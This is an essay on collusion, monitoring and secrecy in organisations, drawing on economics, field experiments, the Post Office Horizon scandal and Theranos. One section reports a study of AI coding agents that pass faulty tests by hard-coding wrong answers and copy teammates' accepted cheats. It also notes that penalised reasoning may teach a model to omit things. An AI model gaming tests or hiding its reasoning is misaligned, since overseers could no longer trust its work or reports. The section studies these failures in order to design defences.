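Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of something the worker would rather hide. The supervisor can suppress the proof but cannot forge it. To prevent collusion, the owner must make reporting the proof worth at least as much to the supervisor as staying silent and taking the largest bribe the worker would pay.

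Suppose a city has agreed to pay £100,000 for a building job that the builder secretly knows will cost £60,000. If an inspector finds and reports the true cost, the city will cut the price to £60,000. The builder would pay up to £40,000 for the inspector's silence, so the city must offer at least £40,000 for a report if the inspector values the bribe at its full amount. But a bribe is usually worth less to the recipient than it costs the payer, since the money is hard to hide and no court will enforce the bargain. If the inspector values each pound of the bribe at 75p, a reward of £30,000 is enough.

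A reward of £40,000 would use up everything the city saves unless the city recovered some of it by paying the inspector a lower salary. If inspectors find proof in one job out of four, the rewards average £10,000 a job, and an inspector might accept £10,000 less in salary for each job. But most people would want extra pay for an income that depends so much on luck.

The city could also reduce what the builder gains by hiding a low cost. Capping the price at £90,000 would reduce the largest possible bribe to £30,000, but then no builder would take on a job that really cost £100,000. In Tirole's theory, the threat of collusion therefore leaves the city worse off even when nobody takes a bribe.

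*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. An inspector who never visits the site has no proof to suppress, so a reward for reporting proof may come too late. They found that the owner can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

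### Dividing what the regulators know

An overseer can also make bribery harder by ensuring that no supervisor knows everything. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that when regulators might take bribes from the firm they regulate, splitting tasks and sources of information between them can leave society better off.

In a simplified example, a water company overstates both the cost of its pipes and the number of staff it needs. It gains £80 million if both secrets stay hidden, £20 million if only one does, and nothing if both come out. A single regulator who knew both secrets could demand up to £80 million for silence, so the government would have to offer as much to get an honest report.

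Now suppose one regulator examines the pipes and another the staffing, and neither tells the other what they find. The first regulator's silence is worth £60 million to the company if the staffing secret stays hidden, but only £20 million if it comes out. Because the regulator does not know which will happen, £20 million is the most they can demand and be sure that the company will accept. The same is true of the second regulator, so the government now needs to offer £40 million in total instead of £80 million.

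Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making such safe demands. A bolder regulator might ask for £60 million and risk a refusal. The division also stops working if the regulators share what they know, or if a go-between tells each what the other knows, much as the informed intermediaries did in the bribery experiment.

This suggests that dividing powers differs from dividing information. Schikora's officials each had a veto, but they shared everything they knew and could talk to each other. Regulators who cannot talk to each other are harder to bribe, but like the consultants behind a Chinese wall, they may miss wrongdoing that can be detected only by combining their findings.

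### AI agents that check other AI agents

A company can easily assign one AI agent to do a job and another to check it, but both may be copies of the same model, and they often read the same files and messages. They may therefore make the same mistakes without colluding.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads in teams of agents. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the required wrong answer on the faulty test.

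Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, its agents cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

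Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record had the largest effect. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 94% cheated after seeing one, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models varied widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, while the rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose to 58%, from 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

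The agents did not need to agree on anything, because they could learn how to cheat from the shared record, which also suggested that the system would allow it. Vaid tested the effect of this apparent permission by changing only the label on the cheat. Agents copied the cheat far less often when it was labelled as rejected by the system, although most still copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

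One experiment came closer to separation of duties by using a second agent, running the same model, to review the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it could evidently recognise cheating by agents running its own model, at least when checking was its only task. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. The review was much better at keeping bad code out of the finished work than at keeping other agents from cheating. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

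Requiring two approvals still gives less protection when both reviewers are copies of the same model. A sentence in the instructions that leads one copy to cheat is likely to lead the other to cheat too, so a company cannot calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. Using different models should reduce this correlation, given how differently they behaved in Vaid's tests. But choosing a reviewer by brand is not enough. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

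Companies can also give each new task to a fresh agent. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over the second problem and read only its predecessor's notes, and 32% among agents that started with an empty record on the first problem. Banks and tax offices rotate staff for a similar reason, but replacing an AI agent after every task is much easier.

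Honest agents can help if they speak up early. After a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the record did not say whether the system had accepted the cheat. When the system had already accepted it, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts the code.

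It is less clear how often agents will speak up outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, and finds no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Those agents may have been unusually prone to misconduct, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. In a DeepMind experiment described by the technology site tbreak, about 24% of agents objected when fake proofs spread through their group. They audited the fakes, warned the others and filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

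Giving such agents a veto would fill that gap, but they would also have to keep using it when their teammates disagreed. The officials in Munich had a veto, but those who objected at first usually stopped objecting.

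## How being watched changes what people do

The officials in Munich took more bribes in pairs than alone, so the added check changed their behaviour. Being watched can also change what people do. That is usually the purpose, since a storekeeper who expects a stock count will steal less. But a worker who sees the manager coming may also drop a faster method because it breaks the rules, and an adviser speaking on the record may give whatever opinion sounds most competent. Economists have proved that more information always helps the overseer under some conditions and does damage under others.

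### When another piece of evidence is worth having

The main argument for watching comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), which studies an overseer who pays for work she cannot see. She sees only the outcome, which depends on effort and luck. A fixed wage gives the actor no reason to work hard. Tying pay to the outcome provides a reason, but it also makes the actor's pay depend partly on luck, and most people want extra pay for taking that risk.

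Suppose the overseer can also get a second piece of evidence, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved that using it in the contract can make both parties better off if, and only if, it carries information about the actor's effort beyond what the outcome already reveals. Let *e* be the effort, *x* the outcome and *y* the extra evidence. The evidence is worthless if, for every *x*, *y* and *e*,

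*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) × *h*(*y* | *x*).

The left side is the probability of that outcome and that evidence occurring together, given the effort. On the right, *g* is the probability of the outcome given the effort, and *h* is the probability of the evidence given the outcome. Because effort does not appear in *h*, once the overseer knows the outcome, the evidence is equally likely whether or not the actor worked hard. She can then leave the evidence out of the contract and be no worse off, so extra evidence never hurts her.

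Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrated the rule with burglary insurance. Suppose a good lock makes a break-in less likely but does not affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the lock, but the size of the loss adds none. The insurer should therefore make the customer pay a fixed sum towards any burglary and cover the rest, however large the loss. Extra evidence does matter in an example from the 1979 paper, where a repairer's pay depends on how long a machine runs, but the machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairer's control. Which part failed is evidence about the repairer's work, so the contract should pay more for the same running time if the part outside the repairer's control failed.

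Even very unreliable evidence is worth something, because the overseer can let pay depend on it only slightly. A simpler model in the lecture shows how the quality of the evidence affects pay. If the actor gets a salary plus a share α of measured output, the best share is

α = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*),

where *r* is the actor's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance that luck adds to the measure, and *c* is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If *r*σ²*c* equals 1, a salesperson should get half of each extra pound. Now suppose the overseer learns how other salespeople in the same market did, which lets her remove three-quarters of that variance. The best share rises to 80%, and the salesperson works harder while bearing less risk than before.

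The theorem leaves out the cost of gathering evidence. Holmström suggested that an overseer could save money by investigating only after a bad outcome, or by checking at random. If a check reveals the actor's effort exactly and the penalty can be heavy enough, even a tiny chance of being checked will keep the actor working. Later theorists found cases in which informative evidence has no value, but according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, these require a numerical coincidence that almost never occurs.

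All this assumes that the overseer can commit in advance to how pay will vary with what she sees. Many overseers cannot. A voter cannot offer a minister a bonus for a good decision, and a client may only be able to keep or replace an adviser, who then works mainly for a reputation.

### Experts who care about their reputations

Prat's model shows how watching an expert can go wrong. It distinguishes between seeing what the expert does and seeing the result. The paper's main example is abstract, but the model applies well to fund managers.

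In a simple example, 80 managers must each either buy a share or bet against it, and the share is equally likely to rise or fall. Half the managers are good and half are bad, but none of them knows which kind they are. Each has a private signal, which might be a hunch or the result of a week's research. A good manager's signal is always favourable if the share is going to rise, but is no better than a coin toss if it is going to fall. A bad manager's signal is a coin toss in both cases. The managers care only about whether their client thinks they are good.

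If they all follow their signals, they will on average trade like this:

| | Share rises, manager buys | Share rises, manager bets against it | Share falls, manager buys | Share falls, manager bets against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good managers | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad managers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the manager is good | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the client sees only whether the fund made money, which it does for 50 of the 80 managers. Of those 50, 30 are good, so a client who makes money will put the chance that the manager is good at 3/5. Of the 30 managers who lose money, 10 are good, so the chance after a loss is 1/3. (Prat's paper prints 2/5 here, but its assumptions give 1/3.) Managers therefore want to bet correctly. Of the 30 managers with an unfavourable signal, 20 face a falling share, so a manager with that signal knows that the share will fall with probability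 2/3 and does best to bet against it. Managers therefore have no reason to depart from their signals.

If the client also sees the trade, the client's beliefs are those in the last row of the table. When the share falls, buying it looks no worse than betting against it, and when the share rises, buying looks much better. A manager with an unfavourable signal can expect the client's belief to average 1/3 after betting against the share (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2) and 5/9 after buying it (1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2). So the manager buys, even though the share will probably fall.

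Once managers ignore their signals, they all make the same trade and are right only half the time. The client realises this, so learns nothing from the trade and still thinks each manager has an even chance of being good. Watching the managers therefore loses the client money and removes a way of telling good managers from bad ones.

The damage from being watched depends on how lopsided the expert's skill is. In the example, good managers are better than others only at recognising shares that will rise, so a favourable signal is much stronger evidence of ability than an unfavourable one. If good managers also recognised at least three-quarters of the shares that will fall, they could follow their signals even with the client watching. The client should then look at the trades, because doing so reveals more about the manager's ability without distorting the decision.

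A client who decides not to look must also keep to that decision. Once the manager has traded, seeing the trade can only help the client judge the manager, so the client is tempted to look. Prat shows that this temptation is greatest when the promise not to look matters most.

Conformity gets worse if nobody can see the results. Only the fear of a visible loss discourages a manager from buying against the evidence. In politics, voters may see the provisions of a health reform at once but wait years to see its effects. Prat concludes that governments should not reveal a decision before people can see its consequences, which is one argument for delayed publication.

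Some evidence for this comes from investment. Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds. Pension fund investors question managers about their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. But the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, found that letting an overseer see results can be unsafe when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, whereas in Prat's model it is always safe. An expert whose results are visible may try to be right as often as possible, while the overseer would accept many small mistakes to avoid a large one. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a dam will burst. Evacuating the valley would cost £1 million, and a burst with people still there would cost £100 million. The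 overseer should want an evacuation, because the expected cost of staying is £20 million. But if people judge the engineer only by whether the forecast was right, advising residents to stay gives the engineer an 80% chance of looking good.

Fox and Van Weelden also show that if one state of the world is much more likely than the other from the start, the overseer should see either the expert's action or its result, but not both.

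These models treat the expert's information as fixed, although experts can often learn more by working harder. Bar-Isaac's *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* finds that public scrutiny pushes experts towards certain kinds of project, but can also make them study harder if success in those projects depends heavily on being well informed. Scrutiny could then improve experts' knowledge while distorting how they use it.

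### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Something like this seems to have happened at the US central bank. In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, learned that transcripts of their past meetings still existed. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used the change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts words into topics to compare what members said before and after the change. They paid special attention to newer members, who still had more of their reputation to build.

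When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members began to cover more topics and cite more figures, which suggests they had prepared more. When it debated what to do about interest rates, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and talked more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The researchers also measured how much each member influenced what others went on to discuss. By that measure, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

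The study measured members' influence on the discussion, though, not whether they set better interest rates. Members may also have moved some of their real arguments into private conversations before the meeting, which a transcript would not record.

Committees can also go wrong in the opposite way. In the model from *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, members who deliberate in secret pool what they know and vote for the conclusion it supports. Under full transparency, each member votes according to the private information they arrived with. Less able members do this even when the discussion has persuaded them that their information was wrong, because outsiders would notice the change of position. Those outsiders might mistake the resulting split vote for independent thinking.

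### A curtain in a phone factory

Factory managers have long assumed that they need to see work to improve it. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, tested this at a plant in southern China that had 14,000 workers and was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, and coloured hats showed each person's job.

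Three students who had grown up in China first spent a month on the assembly lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their colleagues taught them quick ways of doing their jobs, and then the official ways, to use when a manager came into view. In one task, workers attached covers with bar-code stickers to circuit boards. One student estimated that they could apply the stickers at least four times as fast by preparing them in batches instead of handling each board as the rules required. Lines also had more workers than the rules allowed, and the extra ones were sent to a rest area when an important visitor was due.

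The open floor made hiding easier, because workers could see managers coming and recognise them by their hats. Some staff acted as lookouts. The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so they did not use the shortcuts to earn more. They told the students that they needed the shortcuts to meet their targets, and that explaining them to managers was not worth the trouble, because managers would want data that the workers did not have. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. Managers who walked the floor therefore saw slower work than usual and learned little about how the lines really ran. Similarly, a developer who penalises an AI model for what it writes while reasoning may teach it to leave things out.

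Bernstein came back with two new students to run an experiment on lines that made mobile data cards. The original plan was to make the lines more visible. But when the factory hung a single curtain between two lines, a worker told one of the students that the line could be much more productive with curtains all the way round. Bernstein decided to test that instead.

About 16 lines each ran a day and a night shift, making 32 line-shifts. Bernstein chose two lines at random, or four line-shifts, and had curtains put around them for five months. Their average output rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the other 28 line-shifts went from 219 to 218. Allowing for that small fall, the gain was about 25 units an hour. Estimates that compare each line with its own earlier output are lower, at 14.5 to 17 units, or roughly 7%.

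People sometimes work harder because they know they are in a study. That probably does not explain the result, because the night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. The night shift's output rose from 212 to 247 units, while the day shift's rose from 220 to 233.

The curtains hid the workers' conduct but not their results. Engineers still followed each line's output on their computers, and managers could walk in at any time. Analysts noticed the improvement after about a month, and many people then went inside to see what had changed. The experiment therefore does not support hiding both conduct and output.

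Workers gave roughly equal credit to three changes. They could deal with temporary problems themselves, for example by helping at the next station when work piled up. They could try out new ideas before having to defend them. On one line, workers copied down the English error messages on their screens and had a friendly manager translate them, so they no longer had to wait for an engineer each time. They also lost less time to interruptions and to hiding things from visitors. Keeping visitors away might have helped even if everyone could still see in, so part of this last benefit has little to do with secrecy.

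The experiment also covered only two physical lines in one plant, so an unusually good leader on one of them could account for part of the gain. Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output would fall again, because the busy season had begun, and afterwards the factory reorganised its lines. A count of defect-free units would not include injuries to workers or faults that appear only after months of use. The workers said their shortcuts caused no problems with quality or safety, but some of the shortcuts involved cutting the fingertips off protective gloves.

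### Audits of village roads

The phone workers hid methods that helped their employer, whereas Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied people who had theft to hide. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road as part of a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800. An elected village team bought the sand, rocks and gravel and hired the workers, and it could steal by claiming for more than it had used.

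Normally, a project had a 4% chance of an audit by a central government agency. Olken raised this to 100% in 283 randomly chosen villages, which heard about it after the programme had awarded the money but before they began to build. The auditors would inspect the road and the accounts, then read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. All the villages in a subdistrict got the same treatment, so that officials expecting an audit would not alarm neighbours in the comparison group.

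Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Separate teams of engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows away or escapes measurement, so Olken built four short test roads with known quantities of material to see how much would seem to be missing from an honest project.

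In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in audited villages. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the measure includes the drains and walls built alongside the roads, with 29.1% missing in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.9% in audited villages. Olken also compared villages only with others in the same district that had spent equally long in the programme. The estimated reduction for the road alone then shrank to 4.8 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate for the wider measure stayed at 9 points.

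The thieves overstated quantities and reported prices accurately. This makes sense, because anyone can ask a supplier the price of sand, but checking how much of it is under a road requires digging. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, since villages audited during construction did no better than those audited only at the end.

About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural: 38% of villages had not followed the rules on inviting bids, and 17% lacked some receipts. Such findings might embarrass an official but would not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. Audits evidently do more when somebody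 can punish officials for the findings.

More project jobs also went to officials' relatives in audited villages, a benefit that the auditors did not examine. Hiring a cousin may be less harmful than stealing the wages, and some of the relatives may have been good workers, but the increase fits the view that officials moved to another form of favouritism.

Olken also tried using the villagers as overseers. Project teams had to account for their spending at open village meetings, which usually drew only 30 to 50 people, most of them from the village elite. In some villages, Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting, some with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant. The invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers wanted to be paid, but did not reduce missing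 materials, where each villager could leave the checking to someone else. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. Otherwise village leaders could steer them towards their supporters.

A later analysis of the same data suggests that the two kinds of oversight interfered with each other. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that 30.3% of the money was missing in villages with neither audits nor extra invitations. Audits alone reduced this to 19.2%, invitations sent through schools alone reduced it to 21.2%, and both together reduced it to 20.1%, so the invitations added nothing to the audits. Residents of audited villages were less likely to attend meetings or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with the problems. This finding is less secure than Olken's main result because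 it comes from splitting the sample into smaller groups after the experiment.

### Why watching helped in one place and hurt in another

Watching reduced theft on the village roads, slowed the phone workers, and had mixed effects on the central bankers. The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why, but two differences between the tasks explain much of the pattern.

The effect of being watched depends partly on whether the overseer knows what good conduct looks like. The auditors in Indonesia knew that money for gravel should be spent on gravel, so an official who fears an audit will probably steal less. At the phone factory, the official procedures were often worse than the workers' own, so workers who followed them because a manager was watching slowed the line down. The right interest rate is even harder to recognise in advance. A committee member who is nervous about being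 on the record can't be sure which choice is right, and may do what the chairman seems to expect.

The other is whether the overseer can measure the result without watching the work. Holmström's condition is useful here, even though none of these overseers used it to set pay. A manager who already knows how many good phones a line makes learns little more about the workers' effort by standing next to them. But a finished road looks much the same from above whether or not the builders left out some of the sand, so the auditors' visit added a lot. If the government could cheaply dig holes in every road, as Olken's engineers did, it could worry less about missing receipts.

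Overseers who measure results and otherwise leave people alone can mistake cheating for good performance, because people can fake results. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance every day and rewarded them for selling more products to customers. As the targets rose, some employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure over test scores, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

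The model of pay in Holmström's lecture shows why a larger bonus can make this worse. Suppose a bank gains £1 from each genuine account and nothing from a fake one, but cannot tell them apart. Opening *g* genuine accounts and *f* fake ones costs an employee the equivalent of £(*g*² + *f*²)/2 in effort and unease. With a bonus of *b* pounds per account, the employee will open *b* of each kind. The genuine accounts bring in *b* pounds and the employee's total cost is *b*², so the bank and the employee together gain *b* − *b*². A bonus of 50p produces a joint gain of 25p. A bonus of £1, the full value of a genuine account, produces none, because the 50p cost of opening fake accounts cancels the 50p net gain from genuine ones.

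Holmström advises paying less for results that are easy to count when they are a poor guide to what the overseer wants. The phone workers earned a flat wage, so inflating their output figures would not have earned them more money. They still adjusted the hourly totals on the whiteboard outside the curtain to match the target, because managers came over to complain when the totals fell short. The true figures were on the screens inside the curtain and on the engineers' computers.

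## How officials and managers use secrecy to escape scrutiny

Someone who holds the only record of their work has much less to worry about than the phone workers, whose true output the engineers could always look up. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that officials grasp this by instinct. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he argued that a minister is an amateur among expert career civil servants, who protect their advantage by keeping what they know to themselves. Weber accepted that some fields, such as diplomacy, need secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far outside those fields. He said they also resisted when a parliament tried to get facts from its own experts, because a badly informed parliament could do little to them.

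Weber was writing mainly about ministries, but some of the fullest recent evidence comes from the Post Office, a company owned by the British government. For more than a decade it prosecuted people who worked in its branches, relying on computer records they could not check.

### What sub-postmasters could see in their own accounts

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract, often from a counter in their own shop. From about 2000 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system built and run by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office demanded the difference.

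The Post Office's Horizon software sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could make such errors. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office maintained that the figures were always accurate.

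Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had no button for disputing a figure. A Fujitsu witness admitted that this was deliberate, according to *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling on the software in a case brought by about 550 sub-postmasters. Sub-postmasters with a shortfall of less than £150 had to put the money in the till. For larger sums, they could ask for time to pay. Either way, they had to close the accounts using Horizon's figures before the branch could open for the next trading period. They could also ring a helpline to challenge a shortfall, but the Post Office still treated it as an undisputed debt, a finding by Fraser that the Court of Appeal accepted in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021).

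Sub-postmasters could print their transactions, but only for the past 42 days (later 60) and only on till rolls. One Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for a single day at a busy branch would be. Fujitsu held the most important record, which showed every key that staff had pressed. The Post Office had a right to see it, but getting it would have taken time and money. In disputes, the Post Office generally relied on management data that Fraser found confusing and contradictory.

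An error from June 2017 shows how the full log could clear a clerk of blame. A customer wanted to add £100 to a prepaid postal account. The request timed out, and the screen showed the top-up as failed and then, about five seconds later, as successful, so the clerk took the £100. The customer found the balance unchanged and came back, and the clerk repeated the transaction. Horizon then showed that the branch owed £200, although it had taken only £100. In a note on the fault, Fujitsu suggested that the clerk might be to blame. Fraser ruled this out by reading the log line by line, which the clerk could not have done. The Post Office eventually corrected the branch's account.

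Fraser found evidence of 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had caused lasting errors. The version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was much more reliable than earlier ones. Some shortfalls were real, since staff sometimes miscount cash and a few steal it. Without the full record, a sub-postmaster could not show whether a shortfall was real or caused by a bug.

### Who else could change the accounts

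Fujitsu's engineers could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. An inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Engineers needed some remote access to repair faults, but for many years Fujitsu gave everyone in one large support team more access than its own internal documents allowed.

Fujitsu kept no log of these privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, it logged when they signed on and off but not what they did. The accounting firm Ernst & Young criticised the controls in 2011. The most powerful type of access was used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day. Most of those sessions may have been ordinary repairs, but neither side's expert could tell from the logs. Fraser did find instances where remote access had affected branch accounts.

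In 2015 the Post Office was still saying publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove a transaction once a branch had recorded it. That January its chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues while preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee. The email, later shown to the inquiry, asked for the true answer about remote access and added that she needed to say it was not possible. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, contradicted the company's position on television that year and later in court. Fujitsu's own witnesses had accepted that Roll was right by the time they gave evidence in 2019.

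### Questions that the Post Office chose not to ask

Vennells asked a question in her email and indicated which answer would be welcome, but other managers avoided asking. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report on complaints about Horizon. He considered an independent review, mainly as a way to reassure outsiders, and rejected the idea. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. He added that the Court of Appeal might then ask about people already in prison.

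The same year, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. They had not told any of the branches about it. A note for the meeting listed three options. Engineers could correct the branches' figures remotely, but people might ask about tampering. The Post Office could correct the accounts through its normal procedures, but that might show branches that Horizon could lose data. Or the Post Office could leave the errors alone and write off the losses, although some sub-postmasters might be owed money. According to the note, news of the bug could also affect current court cases and give branches "ammunition" to blame Horizon for later shortfalls.

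When a sub-postmaster reported a phantom cheque in July 2013 and talked about going to an MP, a colleague asked a senior official whether to investigate. The official replied, "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things."

Some complainants were told an investigation had taken place. The High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier ruling in the same case, describes a sub-postmaster, Mrs Stubbs, whose MP understood the Post Office had promised a full investigation. Neither she nor the MP ever saw a result. On the evidence at the trial, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu saying nothing was wrong with the equipment.

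The Post Office brought in an outside firm, Second Sight, to investigate Horizon in July 2012. Second Sight reported that the system could be flawed from a user's point of view in some circumstances, but the Post Office went on defending it for years afterwards.

### What the courts did not hear

In most of these cases in England and Wales, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. A prosecutor there must give the defence any material that might reasonably weaken the prosecution's case. Fujitsu's records of faults met that test, and the Post Office had a contractual right to obtain them. In the 42 cases that reached the Court of Appeal together in 2021, the judges knew of no instance in which the Post Office had disclosed any of these records. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which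 Fujitsu's records contained.

Many defendants pleaded guilty, so the case against them was never tested at trial. According to the inquiry, the Post Office often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Some could not pay a shortfall they did not understand, so they had signed accounts they knew were wrong. Their lawyers could tell them that a theft conviction would probably mean prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably would not. Each guilty plea then counted as evidence that Horizon worked. Ismay's report cited the record of successful prosecutions to support the view that the sub-postmasters were at fault.

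In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned in writing that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution, had known about bugs and not told the courts. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. In August 2013 Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of weekly meetings about Horizon's problems, and advised that the Post Office had a duty to keep such records. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters did not see his advice until 2020.

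The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 or more were prosecuted but not convicted. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more lost their contracts or paid for losses that had not happened. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to the affair. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, thought this was a real possibility but could not make a definite finding.

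The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 of the 42 convictions and dismissed the other three appeals, in which the case had not depended on Horizon. According to Solicitors Journal's *Going postal*, the court found that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made a fair trial impossible, and that its conduct was an affront to the court's conscience. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute, and ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people. By May 2025, more than 700 people had had convictions overturned, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*. The government's benefits department prosecuted a separate group of about 100 sub-postmasters, and in July 2026 Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions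 reviews* reported complaints that reviews of their cases were slow.

Consequences for those responsible have come even more slowly. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the inquiry's remaining volumes, which will examine who knew what, were "some months away". The police were waiting for those volumes before recommending charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), an article on a journalist's website.

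### Compartments between people who could compare notes

If one sub-postmaster has an unexplained shortfall, they might be careless or dishonest, but if forty have the same shortfall in the same month, that points to the software. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see all the branches at once, while each sub-postmaster saw only one. This changed in 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published seven sub-postmasters' stories together. Sub-postmasters formed a campaign group the same year, which led to the lawsuit that forced the disclosure of the error records.

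Theranos, an American company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger, kept its secrets partly by compartmentalising information. The evidence comes from the trial of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted in January 2022 of defrauding investors. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025 in *United States v. Holmes*. The company's own device could do only about a dozen types of test. Theranos ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified, while investors believed it was using its own technology.

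American law makes a laboratory's director responsible for the accuracy of its tests. From late 2014, Theranos gave this job to two doctors who were almost never in the laboratory. One was the dermatologist of Ramesh Balwani, the company's second-in-command, and testified to working between five and ten hours in total. The other never visited and signed documents electronically. The technicians who could see quality checks failing on the machines had no authority to stop the testing, and the directors, who had that authority, did not see the failures.

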